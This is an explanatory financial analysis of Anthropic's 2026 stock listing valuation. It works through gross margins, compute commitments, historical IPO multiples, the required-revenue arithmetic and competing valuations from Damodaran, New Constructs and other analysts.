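In August, The Irish Times' *Talk of a $3tn Anthropic valuation shows how markets are changing* (2026) criticized the discussion for being all about revenue and not profit. A fairer comparison would divide enterprise value by gross profit, which is revenue times gross margin. Software companies typically have gross margins of 75 to 80 percent. Anthropic's gross margin is uncertain because its accounts combine the computing costs of answering customers' requests and training new models on one line.

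That line was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. If all of it was spent on serving customers, the gross margin would be 42%. If half was, the margin would be 71%, not far below that of software companies.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's computing spending is split roughly evenly between training and serving. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* reports leaked figures for 2025 of $4.1 billion spent on training and a gross margin of 40%. The source is weak, but its figures are consistent with Anthropic's accounts. A 40% margin implies about $2.8 billion spent on serving, which brings the total to $6.9 billion, and the accounts suggest a total computing bill of about $7 billion that year. So training took around 60% of computing spending in 2025. Revenue has since grown much faster than the computing bill, so the share spent on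 serving has probably risen.

Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at 44%. That now looks low, since Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left after paying for all its computing, including training. The estimate could still be right if the cloud partners' share of revenue counts as a cost of serving customers.

The next table uses third-quarter costs for Anthropic and a 77% gross margin for software.

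| | Multiple of revenue | Multiple of gross profit | Multiple of revenue left after all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $82bn | 15.2 | 21 (half of computing is serving) | 36 |
| Anthropic, $107bn | 11.7 | 16 (half of computing is serving) | 28 |
| Anthropic, $193bn | 6.5 | 9 (half of computing is serving) | 15 |
| Software growing more than 22% | 11.7 | 15 | not applicable |

In the middle case, Anthropic and fast-growing software companies have about the same multiple of gross profit. Whether gross profit is the right basis for comparison depends on how training is classified. Software companies also pay for research, but accountants exclude it from gross margin because last year's product keeps selling without it. Anthropic's products become outdated much faster, since most of its revenue comes from models only a few months old. Training is therefore closer to a recurring cost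 of sales than to ordinary research, so the last column deserves at least as much weight. If a software company spends 22% of revenue on research, the 11.7 multiple becomes about 21 after that cost, still below Anthropic's 28.

The table also assumes that costs move with sales, but many of Anthropic's costs won't in the next year. Sacra counts $69.8 billion in payments due within twelve months of September under signed contracts, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 36% of revenue in the high case and 85% in the low one. Some of it may be for equipment whose cost Anthropic can spread over several years. Still, if sales fell short of forecast, Anthropic would lose margin as well as revenue, whereas a software company would keep most of its margin.

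Margins could also improve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic expects to replace the computing it rented at short notice with cheaper long-term capacity. But Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Payroll is not a major drag on margins, since Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*, counts 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue for each.

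OpenAI's economics are less like a software company's than Anthropic's are. According to press reports cited by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $34 billion of costs against $13.07 billion of revenue, or $2.60 spent per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $1.03 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### New listings in 1999, 2000 and 2021

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has tracked US stock market listings since 1980. His *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) gives the median price-to-sales ratio of technology companies for each year, at both the offer price and the first-day close, using trailing revenue and the basic share count. Using that share count, Anthropic was worth $1.09 trillion at its offer price. It was worth $1.3 trillion at the first close, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at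 $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026).

| Listings | At the offer price | At the first close | Median trailing sales | Share profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 26.5 | 43.0 | $12.1m | 14% |
| 2000 | 31.7 | 49.5 | $12.4m | 14% |
| 2021 | 15.2 | 17.8 | $207.7m | 22% |
| 2025 | 11.8 | 13.7 | $92.5m | 24% |
| All, 1980–2025 | 6.2 | 7.4 | $24.6m | 47% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 31 | 37 | $35.3bn | |

Anthropic's multiple of 31 is twice the 2021 median and matches the 2000 median. Using trailing revenue makes the multiple of any fast-growing company look high, but that was also true in 2000.

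The difference in the sales column is the main problem with this comparison. The median technology company of 2000 had $12 million of sales, so a handful of big contracts could have multiplied its revenue tenfold. A tenfold rise would take Anthropic to $353 billion, more than Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year. An earlier edition, Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025), reports that only 64 of the 856 businesses of all kinds that listed in 1999 and 2000 had sales of $500 million or more in 2024 dollars. Shares in those 64 rose 17% on average on the first day, against 65% for all 856. The most extreme pricing was for small companies, so it is weak evidence about a company as big as Anthropic.

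### Sun Microsystems at ten times revenue

Sun Microsystems, which made the servers behind many early websites, is a better match for size. Its shares peaked at about $64 in September 2000, when the company was worth around $200 billion, a little over ten times its yearly revenue. Revenue had risen by about a third in the year to June 2000, to $15.7 billion.

In 2002, with Sun's shares below $10, its chief executive, Scott McNealy, asked in *BusinessWeek* what investors who bought the stock at ten times revenue had been thinking. For them to get their money back in ten years, he said, Sun would have to pay out all its revenue as dividends for ten years. It could spend nothing on parts, its 39,000 employees, taxes or research, and its sales would still have to hold up.

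More generally, if sales stay flat, the payback time in years is the revenue multiple divided by the share of revenue left for the owners. At ten times revenue and a 10% profit margin, it is 100 years. For Anthropic, a multiple of 18.5 divided by the third quarter's adjusted operating margin of 15%, which doesn't count pay in shares as a cost, gives 123 years.

Anthropic's investors expected its revenue to grow, and three doublings at the same margin would cut the 123 years to 15. Sun's investors also expected growth. Its revenue rose for one more year, to $18.3 billion in the year to June 2001, then fell to $12.5 billion the year after and never returned to its peak. Oracle bought the company in 2010 for $7.4 billion.

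Cisco, which sells networking equipment, is the more worrying case because its business did well. At its peak in March 2000, it was worth about $555 billion, or about 37 times trailing revenue, the same ratio as Anthropic at its first close. Cisco's yearly revenue has since tripled, but its shares fell by almost 90% and didn't regain their 2000 high until December 2025. The comparison favors Anthropic in one respect, because Cisco's buyers paid about 23 times the revenue it went on to earn the next year, well above Anthropic's multiple even in the low case.

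### Cheap for its growth, or too big for its price

On the bullish reading, investors already pay more for companies that grow more slowly. In August, when Anthropic's backers were hoping for a $2 trillion listing, Dina (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* that this would be 43 times the last disclosed run rate. Palantir and Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, had traded at about 55 times revenue. One investor thought a company growing 800% a year should fetch at least 30 times revenue, and that this would make Anthropic worth $3 trillion.

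That comparison depends heavily on the choice of companies. Palantir traded at 49 times forward revenue in May, more than ten times today's median multiple for software companies, so the comparison shows that Anthropic is a little cheaper than the most expensive shares in the market. The multiples may also be calculated on different bases. If the 55 is a multiple of trailing revenue, the comparable figure for Anthropic at $2 trillion was about 100 rather than 43, because it had booked less than $20 billion in revenue in the twelve months to June. The difference in size also weakens the comparison, because a small company can keep up a given growth rate for longer.

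Bears also pick their cases. In *A History of IPO Price-to-Sales Ratios*, Kass (2026) reposts a list meant to show that the greatest technology shares went public cheap: Nvidia at about 2 times sales, Microsoft at 4, and Apple at 14. All three companies were tiny when they listed. The list includes only winners, so it can't show how many cheap listings did poorly. It also doesn't show that the winners were cheap for their time. Apple's multiple was about four times the median for technology companies that listed in 1980, the year it went public, which was 3.4 times sales.

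Sun and Cisco had enough revenue to be comparable, but people remember them because they crashed. The best counterexample is Nvidia in June 2023. It was worth $1 trillion, or 39 times its trailing revenue of about $26 billion, which was not much smaller than Anthropic's. By October 2025 it was worth $5 trillion. So investors can make large gains even after a company with very large revenue reaches a high multiple, but three companies are far too few to show how often this happens.

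Unlike Sun, Nvidia kept multiplying its sales while keeping around 70% of revenue as gross profit. Anthropic had that kind of growth in October and may still have it. Its gross margin might match Nvidia's if half its computing bill is for training and if training costs can eventually shrink. PitchBook calculated for the May valuation of $965 billion that a gross margin below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%, so the valuation depends as much on that margin as on the next run rate.

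## What future revenue and profit would justify these valuations?

An investor who bought Anthropic shares at the $1.5 trillion listing valuation and wants to earn 10% a year for ten years needs the company to be worth about $3.9 trillion in 2036. That would take yearly revenue of $486 billion at a net profit margin of roughly 32%, or $778 billion at roughly 20%. Those revenues are six to ten times the October 2026 run rate. Aswath Damodaran expects revenue to be even higher. The stock research firm New Constructs assumes similar margins but arrives at a valuation as low as $144 billion.

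### The required-revenue formula

A shareholder's return depends mostly on what somebody else will pay for the shares later. If that buyer pays a certain multiple of revenue, the exit multiple, then the company's future value is the exit multiple times its future revenue. Today's shareholders will own only part of that value, because the company will issue new shares in the meantime. The part they lose is the dilution. Discounting what remains at the required return, and dividing by current revenue, gives:

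Multiple now = exit multiple × (future revenue ÷ revenue now) × (1 − dilution) ÷ (1 + required return)^years

Anthropic listed at 18.5 times annualized revenue. For investors to earn 10% a year over ten years, with no dilution, its valuation must grow 2.59-fold (1.10^10). If it then trades at 5 times revenue, revenue must have risen 9.6-fold (18.5 × 2.59 ÷ 5) to $778 billion, or 25% a year. At 8 times revenue, it must have risen sixfold to $486 billion, or 20% a year. On the same assumptions, OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion with a run rate of $50 billion, needs revenue of $648 billion or $405 billion, which means growing by 29% or 23% a year.

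Every exit multiple depends on an assumption about profit, because a revenue multiple equals the price-to-earnings ratio times the net profit margin. The table assumes that buyers in 2036 pay 25 times earnings.

| Exit multiple | Net margin it assumes | Revenue Anthropic needs, no dilution | Revenue needed, 20% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | $1,297bn | $1,621bn |
| 5 | 20% | $778bn | $973bn |
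| 8 | 32% | $486bn | $608bn |

Exit multiples of 5 to 8 times revenue are within the range of today's large technology companies. Cape Fear Advisors put Meta at 6.66 times revenue and Alphabet at 8.36 on 26 October. Nvidia's multiple is about 23, but its net profit was 56% of sales last financial year, based on figures in Fortune (2026). If buyers in 2036 pay only 15 times earnings, an exit multiple of 5 requires a net margin of 33%.

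The $1.5 trillion already counts staff options and convertible notes, so dilution here means shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. For scale, the company sold about 956 million new shares in its listing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, or roughly 5% of the diluted total. Issuing 2% a year to pay staff and raise money would reduce today's holders' stake by 18% over a decade. Starting instead from the basic valuation of $1.09 trillion, with 27% dilution for the notes and options, gives the same $778 billion.

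The required return matters about as much. Raising it from 10% to 13% increases the required revenue from $778 billion to just over $1 trillion. Chan Ahn, whose estimates Webull reports, did a similar calculation for a $2 trillion valuation, assuming a 25% cash margin and a price of 25 times cash flow. He got $725 billion of revenue in 2036 at a 10% return and $950 billion at 13%. The formula gives about a seventh more in both cases. He probably allowed for some $250 billion of other value, such as cash in hand or cash earned along the way, since subtracting that from the $2 trillion reproduces both of his figures.

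Cape Fear Advisors also calculated how much of Anthropic's price was for future growth. It multiplied the company's annualized third-quarter revenue by Meta's and Alphabet's revenue multiples, then attributed the rest of the price to future growth. At a price of $1.5 trillion, that share was 62% to 69%. The same method gives 56% to 65% for Facebook's listing in 2012, at most 19% for Google's in 2004, and over 90% for SpaceX's in June 2026. Facebook's buyers eventually did very well, so a price based mostly on future growth isn't absurd in itself.

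### Damodaran's $1.48 trillion

Damodaran expected investors to price both labs based on their run rates rather than value the businesses. On 28 October, two days after the prospectus appeared, he published his own valuation and invited readers to disagree and choose other paths for the company.

His central valuation is $1.48 trillion, according to 董. He assumes that revenue reaches nearly $1 trillion in 2036, with 27.5% of it as operating profit, and uses a discount rate of 9.74%. He also assumes that each dollar of new capital supports three dollars of additional revenue, so reaching $1 trillion takes about $320 billion of reinvestment. His best case for 2036 revenue is $1.5 trillion and his worst is $200 billion.

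His valuation relies on Anthropic reaching $1 trillion in revenue by 2036, rather than on a high multiple that year. At 9.74% a year, $1.48 trillion grows to $3.75 trillion by 2036, which is only 3.75 times his revenue forecast, or about 18 times operating profit after tax at 25%. But that revenue would be about two-fifths of what Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle now take in together. If value moved in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would be worth $2.2 trillion today in his best case and about $300 billion in his worst. The worst-case value would probably be lower still, because a company that fell so far short on growth would be unlikely to reach a 27.5% margin.

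The margin is also a long way off. Rijo reports that Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was 3% of revenue. Damodaran argues that costs have grown more slowly than sales, with computing costs falling from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. That was true up to June, but computing costs rose to 58% in the third quarter. He seems well aware of how thin the record is, since he compares reading the prospectus to setting a child's college fund from a kindergarten report card.

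### How New Constructs gets to $144 billion

New Constructs calculated what growth and profit a given price would require. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) and *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describe its three cases. In all of them, revenue rises elevenfold in 2026 and doubles in 2027. New Constructs then subtracts $518 billion for planned spending on cloud services and data centers. The last column below adds that sum back.

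| Case | Yearly growth, 2028–2035 | Revenue in 2035 | After-tax operating margin | Valuation | Before the $518bn deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifies the hoped-for price | 56% | $3.6tn | 10% | $2tn | $2.5tn |
| Middle | 36% | about $1.2tn | 20% | $1.1tn | $1.6tn |
| Low | 20% | about $445bn | 20% | $144bn | $662bn |

Profitability explains almost none of the gap with Damodaran, whose 27.5% margin comes to about 21% after tax. The discount rate doesn't explain it either, since New Constructs uses 9.33%, which slightly favors Anthropic. The two models also give similar values for the same amount of revenue. Applying Damodaran's ratio of value to revenue to $445 billion gives about $660 billion, almost exactly the low case before the deduction, though the match is partly luck because his forecast year is 2036. So of the $1.34 trillion difference between the two valuations, the deduction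 accounts for $518 billion and slower growth for about $820 billion.

The deduction is hard to defend. New Constructs treats the spending as a debt, but most of it will pay for computing that Anthropic uses to serve customers and train models in future years. A 20% operating margin already accounts for those costs, so subtracting them again counts them twice. Anthropic's commitments have also grown since New Constructs made its calculation, reaching $900.9 billion by 10 November. Subtracting that amount would give the company a negative value even with $445 billion of revenue.

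Without the deduction, the low case supports a value of about $660 billion, still less than half of the listing price. That is a fairer number for a skeptic to quote. New Constructs expects slow growth because it thinks free, openly available models will keep Anthropic from charging much. Damodaran himself notes that some businesses moved to cheaper open models in the third quarter. New Constructs' low case also assumes more than twice the revenue of Damodaran's worst case.

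### A company with $300 billion of revenue and no profit

Dean Baker, an economist who co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research, objects to valuing companies by multiplying their revenue by a number (*It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, 2026). He tried a Financial Times calculator that does this for Anthropic, and entering $300 billion of revenue and a multiple of 5 gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But he points out that if costs are also $300 billion, the company makes no profit.

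He is right that the multiplication doesn't show this. A multiple of 5 assumes a margin of about 20%, so applying it to a company without profit is a contradiction. His example fits Anthropic less well. He writes that the company owes several hundred billion dollars a year in computing fees, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion up to the end of 2030. The remaining half is spread over the following fifteen years. Some of the total may never fall due, since Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate.

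Even the smaller figures would be hard to meet. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, 45% more than the October run rate. If sales stopped growing now, Anthropic couldn't pay for its computing out of revenue, let alone its staff. If revenue instead grew smoothly from October's pace to Damodaran's $1 trillion, at about 30% a year, Anthropic would take in roughly $600 billion by the end of 2030, and the commitments would use up three-quarters of it. In New Constructs' low case, where revenue grows faster in 2027 and more slowly later, they would use up about 80%.

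Reaching Damodaran's margin therefore requires either growth much faster than the smooth path over the next two or three years, or a long wait for profit. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden, and his co-author make a similar case in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026). They accept that revenue growth has been explosive, but think the spending commitments make a $2 trillion valuation very hard to justify.

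### Phalippou's refusal to forecast

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks exercises like Damodaran's are pointless for a company like Anthropic. He says reasonable forecasts are possible for a mature electricity utility, but Anthropic's main product didn't exist in its present form a few years ago, and the leading lab can change within months. Even if the arithmetic is perfect, he argues, the answer depends on inputs for which nobody has evidence.

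His best evidence is that only 22 points separated the top four model providers in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. A 22-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. He doubts that anyone can earn high margins for decades with such a small advantage. Anthropic's run rate has nearly tripled since April, so near-equal scores haven't stopped one lab from pulling ahead in sales, though they may well limit what it can charge.

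Phalippou calculates that at 25 times earnings, a $1.4 trillion valuation requires $56 billion of yearly profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. This is the same exit multiple of 5 times revenue, but he sets no date for reaching that revenue and no required return. If Anthropic took ten years to reach $280 billion, it would be worth $1.4 trillion in 2036, and a buyer at that price would have earned nothing. For the buyer to earn 10% a year, revenue would have to reach $726 billion by then. Although Phalippou is a skeptic, his calculation makes the price look much easier to justify than it is.

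His objection applies equally to New Constructs' $144 billion and to his own headline valuation of under $1 billion. He can't plausibly mean the second figure literally, because Anthropic already had more than $130 billion of cash and short-term investments. But an investor still has to decide whether to pay $83 a share. The required-revenue formula is useful here because it gives the revenue needed to justify that price without predicting whether the company will reach it. A reader who can't assign a probability to $778 billion of revenue may still have a view on whether 25% annual growth for a decade is common.

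### $82 billion or $193 billion

Forecasting revenue even one year ahead is difficult. Cape Fear Advisors used Anthropic's quarterly revenue to project either $82 billion or $193 billion for the four quarters after September 2026.

The difference comes from whether one assumes that the latest growth rate will continue or that growth will keep slowing. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third. If it keeps growing 47% every quarter, it rises from $17 billion in the third quarter to about $25 billion in the fourth and $79 billion in the third quarter of the next year, for a total of $193 billion over the next four quarters. But revenue had grown 144% the quarter before, so the growth rate had fallen by two-thirds. If the growth rate keeps falling by two-thirds each quarter, revenue grows by 15%, 5%, 2% and less than 1% over the next four quarters, for a total of $82 billion.

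The slowdown path looks too pessimistic given October's run rate. Under that path, fourth-quarter revenue would be $19.6 billion, but $81 billion a year is $20.3 billion a quarter even without further growth. The high path looks too optimistic, because even if October's 14% monthly growth continued through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be below $25 billion.

This one year has a large effect on a buyer's return over ten years. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that after next year Anthropic would match Alphabet's best decade. At a $2 trillion price, a buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year starting from $82 billion, less than from a US government bond, and 11.4% to 13.9% starting from $193 billion. At the actual listing price, each figure rises by about three percentage points.

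Anthropic forecasts 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Euronext, and bankers applied their multiples to that forecast. It is higher than 2028 revenue in any of New Constructs' cases, including the one that supports a $2 trillion valuation, where revenue is about $157 billion. Even if Anthropic meets that forecast, a buyer at $1.5 trillion who wants a 10% annual return still needs somebody to pay more than nine times revenue at the end of 2028.

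### How good have the forecasts been?

OpenAI's revenue target for 2025 was about $13 billion, and it booked $13.07 billion. Albergotti (2026), in *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed its goals for revenue and new users that year. Both can be true if managers set higher internal goals than the target they gave investors.

OpenAI has fallen behind its forecast for 2026 within two months of making it in October. Its run rate has stayed at about $50 billion since late September, so it would have to grow 40% in a month to reach the nearly $70 billion it expected by the end of December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. That is consistent with the forecast, since steady growth from $50 billion to $70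 billion over the last quarter would have brought the run rate to $62.6 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that.

Anthropic has beaten at least one of its own forecasts. For the second quarter of 2026, it projected revenue of at least $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, and reported $11.6 billion and $974 million. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

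Forecasters have also been too low. In April, FutureSearch (2026) gave a median forecast of $643 billion for Anthropic's first-day market value, with only a 10% chance of more than $1.04 trillion. Anthropic closed that day at $1.28 trillion. Its run rate had nearly tripled since the forecast, so a forecaster who got the April multiple exactly right would still have been far too low.

### Will the labs triple again?

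Anthropic gained some of its customers at OpenAI's expense, so combining the two companies' revenue gives a less noisy measure of growth. You and Bye put the combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew to three and a half times its starting level in the first eight months of 2026.

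You and Bye see reasons to expect rapid growth to continue. Growth has sped up even as revenue has risen, which almost never happens at companies of this size. If each improvement in the models opens up new uses and brings in a new wave of customers, revenue can keep rising for as long as the models improve. Coding agents set off the latest wave around the end of 2025, and agents that can do other kinds of office work could start the next.

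Their first argument against continued tripling is that the surge from coding agents may fade once most programmers have them. The surge from ChatGPT faded in a similar way, with OpenAI's growth dropping from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold afterward. Size also limits growth, since tripling every year would make the labs' revenue as large as the present world economy in about six years, an extrapolation that You and Bye call very naive. They also noticed signs of a slowdown within 2026, when the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

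Growth has continued to slow since then. Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion in annualized revenue total $131 billion, 25% more than in August, about three months earlier. At that pace, revenue would grow about 140% in a year, far above the 25% to 29% a year that the two November valuations need at an exit multiple of 5. If Anthropic tripled its run rate again in the next year, it would then need to grow 14% a year for nine years to reach $778 billion.

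You and Bye suggest an earlier test, which is whether combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027. If it does, they argue, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving then. The two valuations together require between $0.9 trillion and $1.4 trillion of revenue in 2036. At the autumn's pace, the labs' combined revenue would reach about $275 billion a year by August. If OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion, Anthropic's would have to triple in ten months for the total to pass $300 billion.
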